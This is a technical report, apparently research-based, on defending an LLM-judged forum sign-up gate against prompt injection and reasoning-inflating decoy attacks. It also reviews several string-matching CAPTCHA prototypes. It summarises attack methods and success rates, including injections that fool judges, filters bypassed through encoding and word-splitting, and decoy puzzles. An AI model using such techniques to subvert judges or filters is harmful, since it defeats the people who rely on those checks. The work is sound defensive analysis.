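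Among the defences that left the model reasonably usable, training protected best. SecAlign++ held the adaptive attack to a 21% success rate, although ordinary performance fell from 0.74 to 0.58. In the Master-RM experiments, training also helped judges that had accepted empty answers. However, a judge retrained against one kind of string can remain vulnerable to another.

An attacker at the forum would have less information than in this experiment. If the gate returns the same refusal for a wrong answer, a detected injection and an unfinished verdict, the attacker can't tell whether to make the text subtler or more commanding. A message about "suspicious content" would reveal that the injection was detected.

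Detectors and filters do worst when the injected text contains no instruction. Geng and colleagues also planted false information in documents that the model used to answer questions. This produced the attacker's answer 81% of the time with no defence, and between 44% and 82% of the time with each defence other than AttentionTracker. A judge can check false claims against a reference answer, but it has none when it grades an applicant's account of a favourite book, and a filter on the wording can't replace one.

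### Injection rates for frontier models

Choosing a better model may help more than adding a detector to a weak one. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, quoted earlier, rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. Geng and colleagues independently tested other commercial models on questions about short encyclopaedia passages. Each passage contained one injected task, with no added tricks and no adaptive search.

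| Model | Attack succeeded | Questions still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 64% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's single-attempt figure, but the tasks have little in common. In the *PIArena* test, a model could answer the question and also add the attacker's advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 must often have done both, since 31% and 97% add up to 128%. A judge gives only one verdict, so neither set of figures predicts how often an injection would turn a FAIL into a PASS.

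Newer models have replaced all of these, so a forum owner who wants a current rate has to measure it with their own question and grading rules.

### Committees of judges

Another approach is to have several different models judge the reply and take a majority vote. Maloyan found that committees of five to seven models from different families cut the success rate of attacks by 47 to 55 percentage points, compared with Gemma-3-4B judging alone. With seven models, the rate for his adaptive search fell from 73.8% to 19.3%.

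The usual justification for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. Maloyan notes that Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet the accuracy condition under attack, and he attributes the improvement to the variety of models on the committee.

As with repeated runs of one judge, majority voting makes an attack more likely to succeed if each judge is more likely than not to be fooled. An injection that independently fools each of seven judges 60% of the time fools the majority about 71% of the time. Maloyan's attack texts transferred between open models in 50% to 63% of attempts, so a committee of small open models could be easier to fool than its best member. Adding six weak judges to one strong judge could therefore reduce protection, because the weak judges can outvote the strong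 one.

Requiring all seven judges to agree would block more attacks but also reject more honest newcomers. If each judge accepts 97% of good answers and the judges' mistakes are independent, only 0.97^7, or about 81%, of good answers would pass.

Maloyan also reports that combining several layers of defence cut the attack success rate from 90% to 15–25%. In a 2024 security contest, the layers were instructions to the model, filters in ordinary code and filters run by a language model. Contestants got past them by writing the attack as program code, encoding its characters, splitting up words or disguising the context. Ordinary code can undo some of these disguises with little computation by converting the text to a standard form before any other check.

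### Screening out decoy problems

An overthinking attack contains even less for these defences to detect, because a decoy problem may not include a forbidden request or a demand for a particular verdict. *OverThink* (Kumar et al.) tested three commercial or open guardrails (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) on material containing decoys, and none flagged the attack.

Two further defenses changed the material before the reasoning model processed it. In the first, GPT-4o removed anything irrelevant to the user's question. In the second, a language model paraphrased the material. The test used stories from MuSR, the collection that includes the murder mysteries. Without an attack, the reasoning model used 540 reasoning tokens and got 60% of the questions right.

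| Protection | General decoy: tokens | General decoy: accuracy | Fitted decoy: tokens | Fitted decoy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Without protection, the general decoy raised the token count to 3,710. Filtering removed little of that increase, and the answers no longer dealt with the user's question, apparently because GPT-4o had kept the puzzle and removed the story. With the fitted decoy, which ties the puzzle to the story, filtering removed the extra reasoning but also some of the facts that the model needed. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 40% for this case. All the accuracy figures are multiples of ten, so each is probably based on very few questions.

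Paraphrasing did better, but it doesn't suit a judge well. The paraphrasing model might correct a wrong answer or make a right one unclear, and then the judge would grade something the newcomer didn't write. Zhang and colleagues found that a paraphrasing defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 81% to 64%. Paraphrasing also requires another model call on text the attacker wrote.

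Kumar and colleagues suggest two further protections without testing them. One is a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of a decoy. The forum could use one only if its provider revealed the reasoning, and the monitor would have to process thousands of extra tokens during an attack. The other is to decide in advance how much reasoning to allow for a request, using only the trusted part of the input. At a gate, the trusted part consists of the owner's rules, question and reference answer, which hardly change between submissions, so the allowance can be a fixed token cap.

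A low "reasoning effort" setting is not a substitute. With that setting, o1 still used about 4,900 tokens under attack.

### Limits on length and reasoning

Ordinary code can limit the reply's length before the judge runs. Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Subversion* recommends strict limits because of the long-filler attack on Alibaba's PAI-Judge. But a reworded question, a 20-token JudgeDeceiver string and many of the shortest ReasoningBomb puzzles would fit within even a 300-character limit. The limit also has to leave room for honest explanations.

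Promptfoo also suggests retokenization, which splits the text into different tokens to break up strings that an attacker has tuned. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, retokenization cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 81% to 63% and led the six models to refuse between 11% and 40% of ordinary queries.

A judge that gives its verdict immediately protects more thoroughly against overthinking, because a decoy has almost no reasoning to lengthen. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, which has no extended reasoning, decided correctly 96.3% of the time with both checks, compared with 99.1% for o1. Their questions mostly had short answers. Judging an explanation of an unreliable narrator may take more thought, so the forum's owners would have to compare both kinds of judge on real replies.

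### A cap of 1,000 tokens

If the owners do want a reasoning judge, they can cap its output. Take the illustrative judge from the earlier cost calculation, with 500 input tokens at $2 per million and output at $10 per million. With a cap of 1,000 output tokens, the most that one submission can cost is

500 × $0.000002 + 1,000 × $0.00001 = $0.001 + $0.010 = $0.011

| Output the judge would generate | Cost without a cap | Cost with the cap |
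|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens (normal) | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| 3,900 tokens (13 times normal) | $0.040 | $0.011 |
| 18,900 tokens (63 times normal) | $0.190 | $0.011 |

With the cap, a million hostile submissions would cost at most $11,000, which is still almost three times the cost of a million ordinary ones. The cap limits the number of tokens but not their price, so the owners should revise it if they change models. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50. At the higher price, 1,000 tokens cost $0.05.

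The cap helps a self-hosted judge even more. At 100 tokens a second, no verdict can take longer than 10 seconds. In the earlier queueing example, one reply in a hundred occupied the judge for 190 seconds, and the average wait was 36 seconds. The cap reduces the average wait to 0.7 seconds.

The owners then have to decide what happens to an answer when the judge reaches the cap without a verdict. Let *u* be the chance that a hostile text drives the judge to the cap, and *p* the chance that it passes when the judge does finish. The attacker's chance of getting in is

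- *u* + (1 − *u*) × *p* if the gate fails open
- (1 − *u*) × *p* if the gate fails closed

With *u* at 80% and *p* at 1%, the attacker gets in 80.2% of the time if the gate fails open and 0.2% of the time if it fails closed. A gate with a token cap should fail closed, because an attacker can get through one that fails open without any injection.

Failing closed also shuts out honest people. Suppose 1,000 of them apply in a month, and the judge needs more than 1,000 tokens to assess 2% of their answers. The gate refuses all 20 of those people, including any who were right. Retrying with a cap of 4,000 tokens would let some of them in, but a hostile submission could then cost $0.052 ($0.011 for the first attempt and $0.041 for the second). Offering a different question whose answer ordinary code can check would be cheaper. A moderator could also read the unfinished cases, as long as an attacker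 can't fill the moderator's queue with them.

The right token cap depends on the judge. In the Amazon study of decoys, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 933 tokens per verdict with no attack, so a cap of 1,000 would probably cut off many honest cases. The owners should record how many tokens their judge uses on a few hundred genuine replies and set the cap above nearly all of them. The cap is another reason to accept only a bare PASS, because reasoning that gets cut off may contain the word.

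### Time limits and rate limits

A 10-second time limit has the same effect as the 1,000-token cap on an idle server, but on a busy one it can refuse people who did nothing unusual. In the earlier example, 40 replies arrived at once at a server that handles four at a time and takes 3 seconds for each. If the clock starts when a reply arrives, only 12 of the 40 get a verdict within 10 seconds, even with no attacker. If the gate fails open, it would admit the other 28 without judging them, and an attacker could open it to everyone just by keeping the server busy. The clock should start when the judge starts on a reply, and a token cap is the more predictable limit.

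Rate limits restrict how many submissions the gate will judge. A sign-up gate usually has to count submissions by network address, because its users don't have accounts yet, and attackers can use many addresses. The limit still makes attacks harder. If an injection works 1% of the time and each address gets five attempts, the chance of success per address is about 5%, compared with 63% for a hundred attempts. An adaptive search that takes 1,000 queries would need 200 addresses.

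A spending limit for the whole site protects the budget, but an attacker can use it up deliberately. At $0.011 per hostile submission, 454 submissions in an hour, or fewer than eight a minute, would exhaust an allowance of $5 an hour. The gate would then have to turn everyone away until the next hour.

The cap and the rate limit work better together. Without a cap, one or two very long verdicts a minute could fill the forum's four places. If the cap keeps verdicts to 10 seconds, filling those places would take 24 hostile submissions a minute, which a rate limit is much more likely to catch.

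### How protections multiply the cost

Protections against injection often add model calls, and an overthinking attack can lengthen each of them. The table is based on the same illustrative prices, a cap of 1,000 output tokens on every reasoning call, and the assumption that a screening model costs as much as a judge.

| Arrangement | Normal cost per reply | Highest cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
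| Immediate verdict | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Immediate verdict and false-reference check | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| One reasoning judge | $0.004 | $0.011 |
| Seven reasoning judges | $0.028 | $0.077 |
| Seven reasoning judges and a screening model | $0.032 | $0.088 |

The false-reference check costs less than a committee because the gate has to run it only when the first verdict is a pass, so a flood of rejected replies would never trigger it. A committee has to judge every reply, so a million hostile submissions could cost $77,000, and a newcomer might have to wait for the slowest member.

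Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of overhead in July 2026. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model several times on altered copies of the input, increased response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced accuracy on school arithmetic from 81% to 55%. The added time and energy rose roughly in proportion to the extra output tokens, which is another reason to prefer checks that generate very little text.

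Rejections of good answers accumulate in the same way. Three screens that each reject 5% of good answers would together reject about 14%, if their errors were independent.

### An order for the checks

Owners who can't replace the judge with an exact-match check can apply the steps below in order. The steps that need the least compute come first, so that most hostile submissions never reach a model.

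| Step | What the gate does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits attempts per address and total spending | Reasoning; the calculations assume independent attempts |
| 2 | Standardises the text, then rejects empty, encoded and overlong replies | Experiments for some attacks; short injections and puzzles get through |
| 3 | Puts labels around the reply and removes any copies of those labels from it | Reasoning; experiments show that labels fail alone |
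| 4 | Asks one strong judge for an immediate verdict, with the reference answer in its input | Experiments on short factual answers; reasoning for longer explanations |
| 5 | Caps the output, accepts only a bare PASS and fails closed | Arithmetic and reasoning, plus the game records on loose verdict matching |
| 6 | Repeats the check with a plausible false reference answer if the first verdict was a pass | One experiment, with unrelated false answers and one kind of attack |
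| 7 | Holds the newcomer's first posts for a moderator | Reasoning |

A committee could replace the single judge in step 4 if a false pass would do serious damage and all the members are strong. The list excludes perplexity checks and paraphrasing because, in the experiments, they harmed honest input too much for what they prevented.

No published test covers this whole sequence. Before opening the gate, the owners should give its full design to a few people, ask them to get in without reading the story, and separately ask them to make the judge reach its cap. They should also run a few hundred genuine replies through the same steps and count how many the gate refuses.

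## Prototype gates that check answers without a language model

An owner can avoid most of these precautions by asking questions whose answers ordinary code can check. Three research prototypes set tasks that require skill with language, yet each checks the reply by comparing short strings. The fiction forum could copy this way of checking, but it couldn't use the puzzles unchanged, because their designers wanted to slow AI agents down or to tell them apart from people and simple scripts.

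### Clues that spell a word

For their Reasoning Gates prototype, Kumar and colleagues give a language model random English words and a list of subjects, and the model writes one clue for each letter of a word. The visitor has to answer every clue and join the first letters of the answers. The easy example in their paper has five clues.

| Clue | Likely answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient epic about the siege of Troy | Iliad | I |
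| Term for the layering of social classes | Stratification | S |
| Simplest geometric figure, straight and unbroken | Line | L |
| Immersive research method of anthropologists | Ethnography | E |
| Discipline that studies human society | Sociology | S |

The gate stores a hash of "isles", computed with the kind of function used in proof of work. When a reply arrives, the gate hashes it and checks whether the two hashes match.

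Some clues have more than one reasonable answer. A solver who thinks of "fieldwork" for the fourth clue gets "islfs", which isn't a word, and can try another answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is why reasoning models do better. On a mixed set of puzzles, o3 solved 61% and GPT-4o 37%. Because the letters must spell a word, a solver with four of the five can also look for the fifth in a word list. If the second letter of "isles" is missing, the only other common word that fits is "idles".

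The gate is supposed to require more computation from the visitor than from the owner. On the hardest puzzles, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to generate a puzzle, and DeepSeek-R1, the solver that used the most tokens, needed about 46,000 to reach a correct answer. The paper reports this ratio as 9.2 and the average for reasoning models as 6.4. The ratios probably depend on puzzle difficulty, since reasoning models used about 4,400 tokens per puzzle on the mixed set, slightly fewer than o3-mini needed to write a hard one. None of the models tested is newer than 2025, and later ones may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts.

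Kumar and colleagues also tested the gate on ten people, who had no help from a language model. Two of the ten got in without internet access and six with it, taking 11 minutes or more on average in both cases. Agents got in on all ten attempts with each combination of model and interface. Agents using a browser took 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with o3. Agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to online services, took 30 seconds with o3-mini and 17 seconds with o3.

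Kumar and colleagues count the poor human results as an advantage, since they suggest that an attacker couldn't hire cheap labour to solve the puzzles. They expect people to get in another way, such as by logging in. The gate would be unsuitable for a forum meant for human readers, because it stops four in ten people who can search the web but doesn't stop any agents. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the body that sets web standards, says that logic puzzles shut out many people with language, learning or cognitive disabilities. It recommends offering a different kind of puzzle to anyone who can't solve the first.

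### Questions about a long report

aCAPTCHA, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2026, is meant to admit AI agents and keep out both people and scripts. The visitor receives a dense technical report of several hundred words with a question about it, and has 15 seconds to reply. There are three rounds. The later reports refer back to earlier findings without naming them, so the visitor has to remember its own answers.

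In one example, a laboratory has flagged five enzymes for unusual readings, and the question is which enzyme's reading was still unusual when the laboratory repeated the test. An early note in the report points to TYR_K3, but a later passage withdraws this, and the right answer is PFK1. Every stored answer is a name, number or label of at most 20 characters. The gate's code ignores capitalisation, standardises the characters and compares the strings.

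The time limit is the main thing that keeps people out. Xu and colleagues calculate from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds for an average round, but they did not test this on people. Their test agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round.

The gate admitted the agent in at most 13 of 20 sessions. The paper reports that 18 sessions stayed within the time limit, but that figure measures only speed. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, and the paper records 47. A session that ends early can miss at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended early. Xu and colleagues say that incorrect answers ended some sessions. They don't say whether the code rejected any correct answers because it didn't recognise their form.

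### Answers computed from the facts

A language model wrote aCAPTCHA's reports and their stored answers together, so a mistake by the model could become the official answer. Xu and Li, the first two authors of the aCAPTCHA paper, removed this weakness in their Proof-of-Agentness prototype of October 2026 by choosing the facts first. The gate makes each challenge in four steps:

1. A program picks some entities and values at random, for instance that a receptor called GABA-A has an IC50 (a measure of how much of a drug is needed to block it) of 0.14 and that another, CXCR4, has one of 8.35.
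2. It inserts these facts into a prepared report with blanks for the names and numbers.
3. It fills the blanks in a matching question, such as which of the two receptors had the higher IC50.
4. It runs a small function on the original facts, finds that 8.35 is larger than 0.14, and stores "CXCR4" as the answer.

The visitor has to recover the two values from a 624-word report full of other measurements. The gate stores the facts in a table, so it doesn't need to interpret the report.

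Xu and Li tested eight small, fast, current models on 100 such questions. The models answered 772 out of 800 correctly (96.5%) and used about 1,647 tokens per challenge. More than 90% of those tokens were input, so a challenge would cost the visitor less than half a cent at the prices used earlier. A hard Reasoning Gates puzzle costs far more, but this gate is only meant to show that a language model took part.

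The server took a median of 328 microseconds to assemble a challenge and check the answer. Checking accounted for about 3.5 microseconds of this. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the reports and serving web pages.

One simple script, which picked out text near the question's keywords, got 21% of the answers right, in about 3 milliseconds each. If the gate allowed five attempts with fresh questions, that script would get in about 69% of the time. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut its chance to 0.9% per attempt, but an agent that is right 96.5% of the time would then pass only 90% of the time, and the weakest model in the test, which was right 85% of the time, would pass 61% of the time. Xu and Li suggest instead that the gate run simple scripts on each question beforehand and discard the questions they can answer.

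### Correct answers that the code rejects

Code of this kind mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. The best measurements come from language model training, where programs mark very large numbers of answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such marking. In mathematics, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually with differences in language, format or notation.

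Some rejected answers differ from the stored one only in spacing. *TinyV* (2025) lists a case in which the checker rejected "f(x)=2x" when the stored answer was "f(x) = 2 x". Checkers handle short phrases worse than numbers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct, and wrong rejections were most common for lists and strings.

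Gemini may have accepted wrong answers in some of those cases, since LM judges tend to err in that direction. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which o3 credited a partly correct set of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a direct comparison on 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

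Wrongly rejecting an honest newcomer usually does less harm than admitting a spammer. The newcomer can try again, especially if the page explains what form the answer should take, while the spammer stays until somebody notices. A gate's owner can also choose questions that suit the checker, which the people marking those science answers could not do.

Still, someone has to list the acceptable answers in advance. Under the aCAPTCHA instructions, the model that writes each question must list two to five versions of the answer, such as "LDH-γ" and "LDH-gamma" for an enzyme, or a concentration with and without its unit. The instructions also include "lactate dehydrogenase gamma" as an acceptable version, but it has 27 characters and the prototype's limit was 20, so a solver who wrote out the full name would fail.

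Proof-of-Agentness requires more of the visitor. Its instructions tell the visitor to give the number exactly as it appears in the report, without converting units, so "140 nM" fails if the report has "0.14 uM", although the two are equal. The reply must also be in a fixed data format and contain nothing else. The 28 failures in the test included both malformed replies and wrong answers. Agents are used to such rules, but people filling in a form would probably break them more often.

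A looser comparison can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepted numbers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. If the forum asked what colour the flames were and accepted any reply containing "green", a script could submit a list of every colour, much as BenchJack beat WebArena's code with a list of numbers. A menu of colours would avoid both problems but make guessing easier.

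The stored answer can also be wrong, and a program that compares strings cannot detect the error. The hard example in the Reasoning Gates paper has 11 clues for the 12-letter word "interverting". Its second clue describes titration, which gives a T where the word needs an N. A solver who got every clue right would apparently spell "iterverting" and be refused. Kumar and colleagues found that 46 in every 100 puzzles from GPT-4o were unsolvable, compared with 4 from o3-mini and none from o3. Their design has another model test each puzzle before the gate uses it, which should catch most such errors but adds to the cost.

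### Questions with one right answer

The larger drawback is that an owner has to give up some kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues took their subjects from five of the six broad fields in a standard classification of research, leaving out the humanities and arts. They argue that texts in that field contain few of the technical names and numbers that make good short answers, and that many of its questions have several defensible answers depending on interpretation.

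This rules out the forum's question, since two readers could point to different contradictions in the same story and both be right.

The owners could ask a narrower question, such as which numbered sentence in the story contradicts the narrator's claim to have been asleep, and store that sentence's number, say 14, as the answer. If only one sentence fits, a newcomer would still have to follow the story to find it. But a script guessing at random among 40 sentences would be right about once in 40 tries, and any spammer who learned the number could share it. W3C warns that such a system needs a vast number of questions, or a program that varies them, to stop bots from collecting them all. A small forum would struggle to write a new story for every newcomer.

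The narrower question also tests less, because a newcomer can find the right sentence without being able to explain why it matters. The owners wanted to see that explanation.

### Where the gate keeps the answer

Kumar and colleagues argue that string matching gives their gate the property they call R2, which is that checking answers opens no new way to attack the server. This holds up well for the checking step because no model processes the reply, so a reply can't inject instructions into a model or use a decoy to lengthen its reasoning. The owner's code still needs a length limit and the usual care with untrusted text, but web developers have long experience with both. The remaining weaknesses are in the steps before the check.

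*A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (Aghaei Nia, 2025) describes a gate that uses Google's Gemini to write an easy question, such as the colour of a clear sky or the capital of France. The server sends the visitor's browser the question and a plain SHA-256 hash of the answer. Aghaei Nia treats this as safe because the answer itself never leaves the server.

A hash hides a value only when there are too many possible values to try. The answer to an easy question is nearly always a common word or a small number. An attacker can hash a dictionary of 100,000 words in well under a second and look for the one that matches. Adding random text to the answer before hashing wouldn't help if the browser also received that text, because the attacker could add it too. Reasoning Gates has equally guessable answers, since each is an English word, but it keeps the hashes on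 the server. If those hashes leaked, an attacker could recover every answer the same way.

The hybrid gate also measures typing rhythm. In its test, all 15 volunteers passed each of their three challenges within two attempts, and two bots failed all 100 of their trials. The test supplied both bots with the right answers, so their trials tested only the typing check. One bot pasted the answers in, and the other typed them with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds between letters. Aghaei Nia acknowledges that a bot could vary its delays at random. A bot that did this and also used a dictionary would probably defeat both parts of the gate.

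### Running out of puzzles

The other weakness is the supply of challenges. A visitor can ask for a puzzle and leave without answering, which takes almost no effort. Kumar and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by answering wrongly, but they do not discuss visitors who never answer.

The owner of a Reasoning Gates site might use each puzzle only once, so that nobody can reuse an answer. A hard puzzle takes 4,900 tokens to generate, which costs $0.049 at $10 per million tokens, about 12 times as much as a normal verdict from the forum's LM judge. A stock of 10,000 puzzles would cost $490. An attacker making ten requests a second would use up the stock in about 17 minutes and spend ten cents, at $0.00001 per request. The owner would lose $4,900 for every dollar the attacker spent. In the earlier example, an overthinking attack on an uncapped judge cost the owner $4,000 for every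 dollar the attacker spent, and a cap of 1,000 tokens reduced that to $1,100.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the puzzles, because the owner generates them in advance and decides when to buy more. The attack therefore can't run up an unexpected bill or keep honest visitors waiting behind a busy model. Puzzles can also cost much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a small reasoning allowance, used about 430 tokens to write each puzzle for non-reasoning models, which would cut the loss to $430 per dollar. But once the stock is empty, the owner has to close the gate, open it to everyone or reuse old puzzles.

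Reusing puzzles is cheaper but lets an attacker collect answers. Even with answers to only 100 of 10,000 puzzles, a script can keep requesting and abandoning puzzles until it gets one it has already solved, which takes about 100 requests on average. At the same price per request, each entry costs a tenth of a cent, whereas solving a hard puzzle from scratch could cost up to $0.46.

aCAPTCHA has the same problem with a smaller stock. Xu and colleagues count 540 different sessions in their test version, because the gate picks one question from three in each part of 20 sets of reports. A script doesn't need to have seen the whole session before, though. The 20 sets contain 180 questions in all, and a table of 180 answers would pass every one of the 540 sessions. A real gate would need far more reports. Xu and colleagues say that owners should retire a set once it has been exposed, but every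 request exposes at least the first report in a set.

Proof-of-Agentness handles abandoned requests much better. Its gate calls no model when a visitor arrives, so 10,000 abandoned challenges would use only about three seconds of processor time. However, an attacker could gradually collect its prepared reports. The prototype's library has 40 reports and 291 questions. If the gate picks reports uniformly at random, a client would see all 40 after about 170 requests on average. Comparing two challenges made from the same report shows which words are fixed and which fill blanks, and a script could then extract the facts from later challenges without a language model. Xu and Li recommend replacing the library from time to time for this reason.

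| Prototype | What the owner prepares | What repeated requests use up |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gates | A stock of puzzles | Puzzles that attackers have not seen |
| aCAPTCHA | Sets of three linked reports with stored answers | Reports that attackers have not seen |
| Proof-of-Agentness | Reports and questions with blanks, lists of names and values | Secrecy of the reports |
| Hybrid CAPTCHA | Nothing, because Gemini writes each question on request | Tokens, at once |

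In the hybrid design, every new question triggers a model call while the visitor waits. The call never includes the visitor's text, so an attacker can't lengthen the call but can trigger new ones as often as the gate allows. A limit on unanswered challenges per address would help all four designs. A small client puzzle of the kind Juels and Brainard proposed, completed before the gate issues a challenge, would also help them all, although an honest visitor would then have two tasks to complete.

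Kumar and colleagues concede that generating puzzles costs more than they would like and that small sites may not be able to afford it. They expect large companies to keep stocks of puzzles and offer them as a service, as Google does with reCAPTCHA. That would spread the cost, but sharing a stock among many sites also gives attackers more places to collect puzzles.

### When an agent runs the gate

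aCAPTCHA also has an optional version with no server. Xu and colleagues wrote a set of public instruction files that an AI agent can read in order to test another agent before working with it. The first agent writes a fresh report and question, sends them to the other, times the reply and decides whether it is right.

The instructions describe the same strict comparison as the server uses, which means removing outer spaces, standardising the characters, ignoring capitalisation and checking for exact equality. But the agent is a language model, and the instructions don't require it to run any code. If it reads the reply and makes the comparison itself, it is an LM judge again, and the reply can contain an injection or a decoy problem. The agent may also have access to files or payments, so a successful injection could do more damage than a false pass at a forum.

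A small program can prevent this if it receives the reply directly, compares it with the expected answer and gives the agent only a yes or no. If the reply first arrives as a message in the agent's conversation, the model has already processed it, and comparing it in code afterwards protects only the verdict.

Writing the challenge uses tokens too. The instructions require the agent to send each question to a second model call to check the stored answer, so a stranger who keeps asking for new challenges makes the agent use tokens on both steps each time.

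Xu and colleagues also propose that two agents test each other at the same time. Each then has to read several hundred words from an unknown agent and reason about them closely. A hostile agent can therefore put its injection or decoy in the challenge instead of the reply, and comparing the answers in code does not prevent this.
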